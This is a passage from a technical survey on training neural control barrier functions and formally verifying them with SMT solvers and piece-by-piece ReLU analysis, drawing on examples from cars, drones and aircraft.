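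The inclusion penalty, in the middle of the list, is there because a network can satisfy the other two penalties and still be useless. It corresponds to neither validity condition. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example built from a Lyapunov function W, which is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls fast enough under some control. The function b = −W − d, with a small constant d > 0, is negative everywhere and so certifies nothing. But if W is suitably scaled and d is small enough, the other two penalties are zero on any finite sample that leaves out the resting point.

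Choosing the states for the inclusion penalty is difficult. A car at 20 m/s and 30 metres from the obstacle is in the allowed region but cannot stop in time. If the designer marks that state for inclusion, no valid certificate has zero loss. Marking too few states tends to produce a small certified set. As So and colleagues point out, the largest correct choice is the set that the Hamilton-Jacobi equation defines, but anyone who can solve that equation already has a certificate. Earlier papers used the set of starting states, or the states from which a simulated controller stayed safe for a fixed time. Neither choice guarantees that a valid certificate exists.

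### Which control input the loss assumes

The rate penalty depends on the input u, so training needs a way to choose u. The simplest choice is a fixed controller, which makes u a known function of the state. The resulting certificate is specific to that controller, and a checker that assumes the same controller can reject a valid CBF. This happened when Zhang and colleagues used dReal, a program that searches for states that violate a formula, to check a 32-neuron certificate for their simplified aircraft under a fixed steering law. dReal returned a state where b was 0.0033 and fell at a rate of 1.30 under that law. With no steering, b would have risen there at a rate of 0.0095.

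When the controller is trained together with the certificate, the steering law doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train a controller with 5 hidden neurons and a certificate with 10 in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*. In their main example, a car drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. Both networks are trained on the same loss, so training can remove a violation by changing the steering or by moving the certificate's boundary. They clip the controller's output to the permitted input range.

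This loss does not reward good driving. The first controller that Zhao and colleagues verified kept the car within the safety bounds of ±5 but far from the line, and they had to add penalties to encourage stability and bring it closer.

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, also train a controller, but mainly as evidence that a suitable input exists. At run time a safety filter computes the input from the certificate, and the learned controller need not be used. In training, they multiply the rate penalty at each sample by the amount by which the filter's best input violates its constraint. A sample where the filter has a solution therefore adds nothing to the penalty, however bad the learned controller's input is. Their certificate also has to work for several values of uncertain quantities such as mass, so the loss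 repeats the rate penalty for each value. Their definition puts no limits on the input, which makes a suitable input much easier to find.

The definition of a CBF requires only that some permitted input works at each state. A loss can express this directly by using the best permitted u in the rate penalty. The rate of b is linear in u, so if the permitted inputs form a box or another shape with flat sides, one of its corners is always a best choice. Training then only has to compare the finitely many corners at each sample. This version fits the definition most closely and is the natural starting point when actuators are weak.

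### Training under input limits

Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, apply this idea to a drone that balances a pendulum, with ten state variables and four inputs. The best input always sets each of the four rotors to either off or full power, so there are only 16 combinations to compare. Random sampling would rarely find the worst states, so a procedure called the critic searches for them. It moves each of 500 states on the boundary of the certified set along that boundary for 20 steps, in the direction that increases the violation. A training procedure, the learner, then adjusts the network at the worst states found, and the two procedures alternate.

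They build the first validity condition into the shape of the function instead of penalising violations. The network enters through

h*(x) = h(x) − (N(x) − N(x₀))²

where N is the network and x₀ is a state that any reasonable certified set should contain, such as the drone hovering with the pendulum upright. The square can only lower h, so training can shrink the allowed set but never enlarge it, and x₀ always stays inside. An extra term in the loss rewards a larger certified set. In one experiment, increasing its weight from 0 to 200 more than tripled the volume. So and colleagues object that this term is never zero, even for the best possible certificate, so it always pulls against the validity conditions.

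After training, 99.00 per cent of sampled boundary states had a permitted input that kept the drone from crossing the boundary, compared with 78.68 per cent for a hand-designed formula with tuned parameters. Liu and colleagues call the learned function "virtually non-saturating", meaning that the filter almost never needs more force than the rotors can produce. But the average violation was 1.75, and a longer run of the critic found one of 15.19. The critic searches for local maxima, so the largest violation may be higher still. A drone reaches the boundary more than once. If each contact had an independent 1 per cent chance of occurring at a state with no suitable input, the chance of at least one such state in a hundred contacts would be 63 per cent.

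The main text gives a training time of about two hours on one graphics card, while the appendix gives 14 ± 4 hours across five random starts. Training time also depends on how many states the critic handles at once. With one at a time, training never finished, because correcting one state can spoil another. Batches of 50 or 100 took 1.88 hours. Batches of 500 took 11 hours, with most of the extra time spent sampling the boundary.

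So and colleagues avoid searching for a suitable input by reusing the backup-manoeuvre recipe. The manoeuvre is now a control policy π that uses only permitted inputs, and b(x) is again the smallest value of h along the way. While the machine follows π, b never falls, because the minimum over a shorter future is at least as large. The policy therefore supplies the input that the second validity condition requires, for any α.

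To learn this function, they simulate π from many states for a time T and record the starting state x, the smallest h along the way, and the final state x_T. Training then pulls b(x) towards

min{ smallest h up to time T, b(x_T) }

Training uses the network's own estimate at x_T in place of the rest of the future. This replaces the three penalties with an ordinary regression and needs no inclusion labels. But a constant function with a very low value also satisfies the equation. So and colleagues exclude that solution by discounting the distant future during training and gradually removing the discount.

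The result depends on the policy. For the car, a policy that brakes at half strength gives d − v²/a and requires 66.7 metres at 20 m/s instead of 33.3. For this reason, So and colleagues repeat the process, using the safety filter from one round as the policy for the next. In theory the certified set cannot shrink from round to round, and in their experiments two or three rounds were enough. In simulation they applied the method to a model of an F-16 with 16 state variables. On a task with two drones, they report 90 per cent fewer unsafe states than the next best method. They stress that the theorem applies to the exact function and that, without verification, they cannot claim a safety guarantee for the network that approximates it.

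### Training time and the choice of activation

Most of the theory for continuous motion assumes that b has a gradient everywhere, so Dawson and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) in their survey. Zhang and colleagues prefer ReLU, partly because they find it faster to train. They compared networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each on the simplified aircraft, on a spacecraft that has to hold its distance from another, and on Darboux, a standard test system with two state variables and no control input.

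| System | Activation | Training time | Certified volume | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | ReLU | 28.53 s | 2.27 | 14.64 s |
| Darboux | Sigmoid | 51.14 s | 1.62 | over 3 hours |
| Darboux | Tanh | 69.49 s | 2.8 | over 3 hours |
| Aircraft | ReLU | 71.44 s | 4.99 | 273.37 s |
| Aircraft | Sigmoid | 78.66 s | 2.17 | over 3 hours |
| Aircraft | Tanh | 76.49 s | 3.50 | over 3 hours |
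| Spacecraft | ReLU | 879.39 s | 0.20 | 13,906.19 s |
| Spacecraft | Tanh | 953.47 s | 0.22 | method not applicable |

The ReLU networks trained fastest on all three systems, but the advantage is large only on Darboux. On the other two it is between 7 and 9 per cent, which could be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues report only one time per network and no measure of spread. The gap in checking time is much larger, partly because they checked the ReLU networks with their own algorithm and the others with general-purpose solvers. The spacecraft result for tanh is unclear, because they report a safety violation in the text but list the method as not applicable in the table.

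No activation consistently gives the largest volume. The aircraft's volume of 4.99 is not comparable with the 37.76 for the one-layer network in the SOS comparison, because Zhang and colleagues trained that network for a different steering law.

### Between the samples

A loss of zero means that every sampled state passed, but other states can still fail. In the car example, with full braking as the input, the rate condition holds at boundary samples with speeds of 2, 4, 12, 14, 22 and 24 m/s but fails at 19 m/s. Random sampling would soon expose this problem because half of all speeds fail. With more state variables, a region of failure can be wide in every direction and still be hard to hit. If it spans 5 per cent of the range of each variable, it fills 1 in 400 of a two-dimensional state space, and 10,000 random samples would hit it about 25 times. In six dimensions it fills 1 part in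 64 million, and a million random samples would have about a 98 per cent chance of missing it.

A certificate can fail on a set with no volume, which a random sample hits with probability zero. If b is smooth and the dynamics are continuous, a clear violation of the second validity condition at one state, for every permitted input, extends to all nearby states, so the failure has volume. But with a ReLU network, the condition can hold on every linear piece and fail only at a corner, as Zhang and colleagues show at the tip of their diamond, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. The boundary b = 0 has no volume either, so Zhao and colleagues apply the rate penalty in a narrow belt around it, where |b| is at most a small constant.

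They use the margin ε to cover the gaps between samples. In the line-following example, they first trained on a grid of 256 × 256 states with no margin, and the resulting candidate failed formal verification. After they raised the margin on the rate penalty to 0.01, the retrained networks passed. The first candidate may still have been valid, because their solver worked with an approximation of the network and may have needed the margin to compensate.

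Without the solver, the margin would not have been a proof either. A state can lie up to 0.025 from the nearest grid point, so a margin of 0.01 covers it only if the rate of b changes by at most 0.4 per unit of distance, and the loss doesn't enforce that limit.

Dawson, Qin and colleagues report small violations scattered across the state space. They argue that these cause at most a temporary overshoot, citing a theory of "almost Lyapunov" functions that allows violations in sufficiently small regions. Applying the theory requires an upper limit on the size of those regions, which plots of two-dimensional slices cannot provide. They concede that good simulation results cannot replace rigorous verification.

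A high loss is more informative than a low one. Zhang and colleagues stopped training one network after three passes through the data and another after five, and in both cases the certified set overlapped the forbidden region. They found no such overlap in two networks that completed training.

### The learner and the checker

Training can use the violations that a checker finds. The learner trains a network on samples, and the checker searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state where one of the conditions fails. If it finds one, the state is added to the training data and the learner trains again. This method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), and it came from the automatic construction of computer programs. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) applied it to neural barrier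 certificates. The learner doesn't have to guarantee a correct network, because the loop accepts one only after the checker has proved that no counterexample exists.

Adding one counterexample to thousands of training states changes the loss very little, and the network may change only enough to satisfy the conditions at that state. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) therefore adds a cluster of points around each counterexample. The method trains the controller and the certificate together until the loss is zero, then runs Marabou, a checker for neural networks that finds a violation whenever one exists.

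The loop is not guaranteed to end. Each counterexample rules out failure at only one state, and infinitely many remain. Correcting a violation in one place can also create one elsewhere, as Liu and colleagues found with their critic. The chosen network may even be too small to represent a valid certificate that satisfies all the penalties. Suppose the designer wants the car's certified set to include the state at 40 metres and 20 m/s, from which the car can stop with 6.7 metres to spare. A valid boundary with three straight pieces between 0 and 20 m/s requires at least 44.4 metres at that speed, so a learner limited to three pieces can never satisfy both the checker and the inclusion penalty. Five pieces would be just enough, but the designer cannot tell from the loss or the counterexamples that the network is too small.

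In practice, Peruffo and colleagues stop their loop at a timeout, and the one in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) runs until it finds a proof or someone stops it. The overview *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) says that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive, but reports that it works surprisingly well on many different problems.

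The loop also multiplies the time spent checking. For the ReLU spacecraft network, training took about 15 minutes and the proof almost four hours. Ten rounds of that length would take about two and a half hours of training and about 39 hours of checking, although the checking could be shorter because finding a counterexample can be much quicker than proving that there is none.

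## Why checking a learned certificate is hard

General-purpose solvers run for hours without returning an answer on some certificates with only a few dozen neurons. Both the network and the system's dynamics contribute to the difficulty.

### The question as a formula

A certificate b is invalid if some state x satisfies

b(x) ≥ 0 and [ h(x) < 0, or ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) < −α(b(x)) for every u in U ]

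To test a certificate b, a checker uses a formula that describes counterexamples. A counterexample is a state in the certified set that is either forbidden or has no permitted input that keeps b from falling too fast. If the checker proves that no state satisfies the formula, b is valid. At the corners of a ReLU network, ∇b has several candidate values, so the formula needs extra clauses. By Nagumo's theorem, the checker only has to check for a suitable input at states where b(x) = 0.

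The words "for every u" are hard to handle because most solvers search for values that make a formula true and cannot test all inputs at each state. Zhang and colleagues remove them with Farkas's lemma, which says that if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by some set of non-negative weights and adding them gives a contradiction. In the three-piece car network, the slope at 19 m/s is 2.5 seconds, so at the boundary the input must satisfy −19 − 2.5u ≥ 0, while the brake limit requires u + 6 ≥ 0. Multiplying the brake limit by 2.5 and adding the two gives −4 ≥ 0, so no permitted input satisfies the condition.

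The checker can therefore search for a state together with a set of weights, one for each limit on the input and one for the rate condition. For a drone with four rotors, each with a lower and an upper limit, this adds nine unknowns. The rest of the formula consists of the network b, the requirement h and the dynamics f and g. Either the network or the dynamics alone can make the search hard.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

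*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, and it involves no dynamics. A yes-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts believe that none exists.

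The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solution sets each letter to true or false so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

If all three terms are 0, the neuron outputs 1 and y is 0. If at least one term is 1, the neuron outputs 0 and y is 1, however many terms are true. The y values of n clauses therefore add up to n only if every clause is true, so the network can output n only if the puzzle has a solution.

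But a network accepts any real number, and A = ½ is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues add neurons to exclude such values, but their published expression is zero at ½, which is within the range they permit, so it excludes nothing. This is easy to fix with two neurons that compute |A − ½|, which, for A between 0 and 1, equals ½ only at A = 0 and A = 1.

This repair turns the puzzle into a question about a certificate. For k letters and n clauses, let b be the sum of all the y's and all the terms |A − ½|, minus n + k/2. On the cube where every letter lies between 0 and 1, b is never positive, and it is zero exactly at the solutions of the puzzle. If the cube is the forbidden region, the first validity condition fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast and exact checker for that condition would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, even if it handled only networks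 with one hidden layer.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) also proves hardness for networks with one layer and simple specifications. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a missing step in the proof that the problem is in NP. The evidence for a "yes" answer is an input to the network, which a computer can check quickly only if its numbers don't need too many digits.

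Anyone can confirm a violation by putting the state into the certificate's formula and seeing that it breaks a condition, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that no such state exists. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) accordingly describes verification of two-layer networks as coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for problems where a counterexample can be checked quickly.

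### Neurons and state variables

The puzzle needs one state variable for each letter, so it becomes hard only when there are many state variables. With few of them, most on-off patterns of the neurons cannot occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line if there are two state variables, and along a flat plane if there are three. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* cites the bound that m such cuts divide a space of d dimensions into at most on the order of m^d regions, and never more than 2^m. The exact maximum for one hidden layer is:

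| State variables | Most linear pieces with 32 neurons | Most linear pieces with 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 5,489 | 43,745 |
| 6 | 1,149,017 | 83,278,001 |

Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the maximum number of pieces by about 4 with two state variables, by 8 with three and by 72 with six. For a fixed number of state variables, the work of visiting every piece grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, but the exponent is the number of state variables.

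*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this exponent is hard to avoid. Simple enumeration is "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the input dimension, even for a single hidden layer whose neurons each have only a few small weights. The paper suggests getting around this with special architectures, or with training methods that guarantee easy checking.

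These are worst cases. The pieces that matter are those the boundary b = 0 passes through, and trained certificates have far fewer of them. On the two-variable Darboux system, Zhang and colleagues counted 20 such pieces with 32 neurons and 548 with 1,024 neurons, so the count grew roughly in proportion to the network's size. On the three-variable aircraft, going from 32 to 128 neurons raised the count from 436 to 5,695, a factor of 13. This is close to the factor of 16 expected if the count grew with the square of the number of neurons, where the exponent of two is the dimension of the boundary surface. In an eight-variable test system, a network with 16 neurons could divide the state space into as many as 39,203 pieces, but its boundary crossed only 37.

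### Sines, exponentials and a small tolerance

The dynamics bring a different problem, because the functions in them affect whether an algorithm can decide the formula. An algorithm can always decide a formula that contains only polynomials, although *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) points out that the known algorithms have very high complexity. If the formula may also contain sines, no algorithm can decide every case. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula with sines can express that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether such a solution exists.

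Any vehicle that turns is likely to have sines in its dynamics. The certificate itself contains exponentials if its network uses sigmoid or tanh activations. No one yet knows whether a general algorithm can check formulas with exponentials but no sines.

The state of a real machine is bounded, and a bounded region contains only finitely many whole numbers, so this particular construction no longer works. Exact answers are still a problem, though. A computer can calculate the value of an expression to any number of digits, which will eventually show that a nonzero value isn't zero but can't prove that a value is exactly zero.

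Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by not insisting on an exact answer in borderline cases. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

- "unsat": no state satisfies the formula.
- "δ-sat": some state satisfies a loosened formula, in which every equation f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ and every inequality f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ.

When both answers are true, the solver may return either. Gao and colleagues prove that, on a bounded region, there is a procedure that always finishes with a correct answer, even for formulas with sines, exponentials and solutions of differential equations.

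For a single equation f = 0, the proof uses a procedure that never has to decide whether a number is exactly zero. It computes f to within δ/8 at every point of a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any state and its nearest grid point. If some computed value is below δ/2 in absolute value, the true value there is below 5δ/8 in absolute value, so "δ-sat" is correct. Otherwise, the absolute value of f is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore at least δ/8 everywhere, so "unsat" is correct.

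The tolerance makes the problem decidable, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the problem with sines and exponentials is still NP-complete. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) extends the result to formulas that combine "for every" with "there is", as long as all variables have bounds. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) provides algorithms for such formulas and tests them on the search for Lyapunov functions. In principle, a solver of this type could handle the certificate formula with "for every u" still in it.

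### Why "δ-sat" does not refute a certificate

"Unsat" proves that the certificate has no violation, but "δ-sat" does not settle whether it has one. The perfect car certificate b = d − v²/(2a) shows why. On its boundary, full braking keeps b constant, so the best rate is zero and there is no violation. But the loosened formula can be satisfied by a state where the best rate is merely below δ, so the solver may answer "δ-sat" for this valid certificate, however small δ is.

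If b satisfies both conditions by more than δ, including in a thin band around its boundary, the loosened formula has no solution and the solver must return "unsat". A δ-decision procedure is therefore sound for all certificates but complete only for those with enough slack, which is another reason to train with a margin.

Gao and colleagues argue that "δ-sat" is a useful warning in any case, because a system that a tiny perturbation makes unsafe is hardly safe. That is persuasive when the formula describes only the machine, but when it also includes a certificate, the fragile part may be the certificate rather than the machine. For the repaired three-piece car network, full braking raises b only very slowly just below 20 m/s, so a solver may return "δ-sat" there even though the car has more than 16 metres to spare.

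### How a solver searches

An SMT solver combines a logic solver with an arithmetic solver. In the formula, each ReLU neuron has two cases, on or off. The logic solver picks a case for every neuron, and the arithmetic solver tests whether the resulting equations and inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, the logic solver tries another combination. With n neurons, there can be 2ⁿ combinations to try.

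The two most common solvers in this field, Z3 and dReal, differ mainly in their arithmetic. Z3, from Microsoft Research, calculates exactly and can decide polynomial formulas without any tolerance, but the class of formulas it can decide excludes sines and exponentials. dReal, which grew out of work by Gao and colleagues, accepts these functions and gives δ-decisions, which allow a tolerance δ. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces a logical proof of its answer, which a separate theorem prover can check.

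dReal works with boxes, each of which gives every variable a range. Over a box it computes a range that is certain to contain all values of an expression. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the equation is x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, the left side lies between −15 and −2, so it cannot be zero and the solver discards that half of the box. When it cannot discard anything, it splits the box and continues with the parts. If no boxes remain, the answer is "unsat". If a box shrinks below a preset width and the solver still cannot discard it, the answer is "δ-sat".

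The computed ranges can be much wider than the true ones. Under full braking, the rate of change of the perfect car certificate is −v + v, which is always zero. For speeds between 10 and 14 m/s, a solver that treats the two terms separately gets a range of −4 to 4. Smaller boxes give tighter ranges, but halving a box's width in each of d variables splits it into 2^d boxes.

### Running times on trained networks

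Zhang and colleagues ran both solvers on their trained certificates. Where the table gives two numbers of neurons, the network has two hidden layers.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | dReal | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 20 | 0.36 s | over 3 hours |
| Darboux | 2 | 32 | 1.27 s | over 3 hours |
| Darboux | 2 | 64 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |
| Darboux | 2 | 10 + 10 | 7.70 s | 15.81 s |
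| Darboux | 2 | 16 + 16 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |
| Aircraft | 3 | 32 | over 6 hours | over 6 hours |
| Test system | 8 | 8 | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |

dReal's time on Darboux rises by a factor of more than 8,500 when the network grows from 32 to 64 neurons. The certificate does not become much more complicated, since the number of linear pieces on its boundary rises only from 20 to 47. dReal starts without information about which combinations of neurons matter. A checker that uses the linear pieces finished the 64-neuron network in about two seconds.

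The number of state variables is a more likely cause of the eight-variable system's three-hour timeout than the size of its network. The network has only 8 neurons and so at most 256 on-off patterns, which is too few to explain the timeout.

On Darboux, Z3 finished checking the network with two layers of 10 neurons in 16 seconds but did not finish the one with a single layer of 20. This may be because the two-layer network has 4 pieces on its boundary and the other has 13, but with only one network of each size, it could also be chance. Z3's timeouts on the aircraft are little evidence of how the network affects checking, because the aircraft's dynamics contain sines and cosines.

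General-purpose solvers are slow even when the query leaves out the system's dynamics. Katz and colleagues tested networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Neither Z3 nor CVC4, a similar solver, solved any of eight simple queries within four hours. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks, solved each in 2 to 93 seconds. It delays splitting a neuron into its active and inactive cases until the search requires it, and often never has to.

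The same experiments show that checking a trained network can take far fewer case splits than the worst case. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible on-off patterns, a 91-digit number. Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the networks with about 37,000 case splits per network. These proofs still took an average of 2.7 hours each, and Reluplex ran out of time on four other networks. Apart from the ReLU neurons, Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so it cannot check the rate condition for a system with nonlinear dynamics.

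*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives a result against the idea that hard-to-verify networks are rare accidents, which a little random noise in the weights would remove.

### Fossil

The software tool Fossil combines a learner with an SMT solver in a counterexample loop. The first version, from 2021, produced Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates for continuous-time systems. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added support for discrete-time systems and certificates for richer requirements, such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe region and then staying near the target. Users can choose Z3, dReal or CVC5 as the solver.

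The user describes the problem in a short text file. In one example from Edwards and colleagues, the goal is to prove that a system with two state variables and polynomial dynamics is stable near the origin. The file specifies 1,000 training samples and a network of five neurons that square their input. This makes the network a quadratic polynomial, which Z3 can check exactly. With tanh neurons, the user would need dReal.

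Fossil 2.0 can also train a controller together with the certificate. It then checks the certificate only for that controller, so the formula has no "for every u". Edwards and colleagues stress that the result is therefore not a control certificate.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested Fossil 2.0 in 2025 on seven systems with two to four state variables, trying five activation functions on each with a one-hour limit. Fossil found and proved a certificate in 24 of the 35 combinations. The results depended heavily on the activation. On the four-variable system, a network of five neurons took 7 seconds with the hyperbolic cosine and 34 minutes with tanh, and it failed with the sigmoid. On the aircraft with a fixed steering law, ten tanh neurons took about two minutes. Fossil failed with all five activations on one two-variable system, whose starting and unsafe regions have irregular shapes.

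Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the comparison to promote their own tool, which builds certificates from trainable sines and cosines and solved all seven systems. They gave Fossil networks with the same number of layers and neurons as their own. The largest had 15 hidden neurons, and larger networks might have succeeded where these failed. The times cover training as well as checking, so a failure could also have come from training.

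## Exact checking, piece by piece

A ReLU network has a constant gradient on each linear piece, so a checker that handles one piece at a time can put a fixed gradient into the rate condition. Apart from the dynamics and the input limits, the formula then contains only the linear inequalities that define the piece. But there may be very many pieces, and the network has no single gradient at the corners between them.

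### A violation at a single point

The diamond b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| shows why a checker cannot skip the corners. Zhang and colleagues combine it with the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

and put no limit on the input u. The allowed region is a disc of radius 3 around the origin, so the diamond lies well inside it and the first validity condition holds.

On the upper right edge of the diamond the gradient of b is (−1, −1), and b changes at the rate −u − 5x₂. Since x₂ = 1 − x₁ on this edge, b does not fall as long as u ≤ −5 + 5x₁. On the upper left edge the gradient is (1, −1), the rate is 2x₁ + u − 5x₂, and x₂ = 1 + x₁, so the condition becomes u ≥ 5 + 3x₁. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they pull in opposite directions:

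| Boundary state | Inputs that keep b from falling |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | u ≤ −4.5 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | u ≤ −4.95 |
| (0, 1) | none |
| (−0.01, 0.99) | u ≥ 4.97 |
| (−0.1, 0.9) | u ≥ 4.7 |

At the tip, the velocity is (u, 5). After a short time t, the state is close to (ut, 1 + 5t), where b is about −(|u| + 5)t. Even with the best choice, u = 0, b falls at a rate of 5.

A controller cannot avoid this by staying away from the tip. Everywhere in the diamond, x₁ is at most 1 − |x₂|, so in the upper half x₂ rises at a rate of at least 6x₂ − 1. From x₂ = 0.5, the state leaves the diamond within 0.16 time units, whatever the input. It also eventually leaves from any state with x₂ above 1/6 and, by symmetry, from any state with x₂ below −1/6. A large part of the certified set is therefore useless, although only two boundary points fail the test.

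At the other two corners, some input u keeps the state in the diamond. At (1, 0), for example, the velocity is (1 + u, −1), so any u ≤ −2 works.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on this system and examined its corner at (−0.19, 2.91), where four pieces meet. A negative input raises b in all four, so a sufficiently large one satisfies the condition in every piece, and they conclude that the corner does not compromise safety. The reasoning about signs is correct, but with the dynamics as printed, this state cannot belong to any valid certified set. From there, x₂ rises at a rate of more than 11 while the state is in the disc, so the state leaves the disc within 0.01 time units. Either the coordinates contain a misprint or the network fails somewhere else on its boundary.

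### Which directions stay inside

Nagumo's theorem handles corners through the tangent cone. For a boundary state x of the certified set D, the tangent cone T(x) contains every direction z that satisfies

lim inf (as τ → 0) of dist(x + τz, D)/τ = 0

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of D. A short step of length τ in such a direction may leave the set, but only by an amount that is negligible compared with τ. The set can be made invariant if at every boundary state some permitted input u puts the velocity f(x) + g(x)u into T(x).

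On a smooth stretch of boundary, T(x) is the half-space of directions in which b does not fall. At a corner of a ReLU network several pieces meet, and Zhang and colleagues work out the cone piece by piece. Let w be the gradient of b in one of these pieces. Some neurons switch at x, meaning that their weighted sums are exactly zero there. Let aⱼ be the gradient of neuron j's sum. The piece contributes all directions z for which

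- w·z ≥ 0,
- aⱼ·z ≥ 0 for every switching neuron j that is on in this piece,
- aⱼ·z ≤ 0 for every switching neuron j that is off in this piece.

The tangent cone is the union of these contributions. The first inequality keeps b from decreasing, and the others keep the state in the piece where w is the gradient of b. Inside a piece, no neuron switches, so only the first inequality remains.

At the tip of the diamond, z = (u, 5). The right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0 to keep the state on the right and −u − 5 ≥ 0 to keep b from falling, but no u satisfies both. The left-hand piece requires u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5, which is also impossible. An input of −5 satisfies the right-hand condition on b, but it moves the state to the left, where b falls at a rate of 10.

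The safety filter must change in the same way. At a corner, it solves one quadratic program, with the extra inequalities, for each piece that meets there. It then applies the solution that changes the proposed input least.

### Listing the pieces

Zhang and colleagues turn these conditions into a three-stage algorithm. It first divides the state space into a grid of box-shaped cells and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for b over each one. If both limits have the same sign, the boundary b = 0 does not cross the cell, so the algorithm drops the cell.

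In each remaining cell, the algorithm computes a range for every neuron's sum. A neuron whose range lies entirely above or below zero is on or off throughout the cell, so the algorithm tries both cases only for the other neurons. If 5 of 32 neurons are undecided, there are 32 on-off patterns to try instead of 4.3 billion. The algorithm then uses a linear program to test whether each pattern occurs at some boundary state in the cell. It also lists the groups of pieces that share a boundary state.

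Finally, it solves small optimisation problems. For each piece, one problem is to find the lowest value of h on the boundary, which shows whether the certified set touches the forbidden region. Another is to find a boundary state with no suitable input u, using the weights from Farkas's lemma instead of checking every u. Where pieces meet at a corner, this search needs a separate set of weights for each piece, because the corner fails only if every piece fails.

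The check is much easier when the input has no limits and g is constant. A piece then passes whenever w·g is not zero, because a large enough input can always raise b. If f is also linear, a linear program can decide whether each remaining piece passes. At a corner, it is enough to find one input that keeps b from falling on any of the pieces that meet there.

Zhang and colleagues timed the listing and the checking separately:

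| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Pieces on the boundary | Listing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 20 | 13 | 0.39 s | 0.04 s | 0.43 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 512 + 512 | 1,150 | 619.10 s | 0.75 s | 619.85 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 169.51 s | 15.56 s | 185.07 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 32 + 32 | 1,324 | 218.86 s | 54.51 s | 273.37 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 64 + 64 | 6,545 | 11,730.28 s | 18.22 s | 11,748.50 s |
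| Spacecraft | 6 | 8 + 8 + 8 | 270 | 78.77 s | 10.23 s | 89.00 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 16 + 16 + 16 | 32,937 | 1,261.60 s | 501.06 s | 1,762.67 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32 + 32 + 32 | 207,405 | 12,108.11 s | 1,798.08 s | 13,906.19 s |

The spacecraft networks have three layers on paper, but their written form shows ReLUs after only the first two.

The SMT solvers do much worse on the larger networks. Of the Darboux and aircraft networks in the table, dReal finished only the one with 20 neurons and Z3 finished none. Zhang and colleagues could not apply either solver directly to the spacecraft. Piece-by-piece checking spends nearly all its time finding the pieces, 99.8 per cent of it for the aircraft network with two layers of 64 neurons.

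The checking time depends only partly on the number of pieces. The aircraft networks with 128 neurons in one layer and with 64 in each of two layers have similar numbers of boundary pieces, but the two-layer network took 63 times as long. This is probably because the neurons' ranges become too wide in deeper layers, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. More neurons then look undecided, and the algorithm tries many patterns that never occur. Zhang and colleagues suspect the same and expect that tighter ranges would help.

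The grid also requires more computation as state variables are added. In the eight-variable test system, a network with 16 neurons took 35 seconds, although its boundary crosses only 37 pieces.

The algorithm's check of the first validity condition also has a gap, because the program tests h only where b = 0. If a small obstacle lay entirely inside the certified set, the boundary would never touch it, and every piece could pass.

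### A false alarm from a fixed controller

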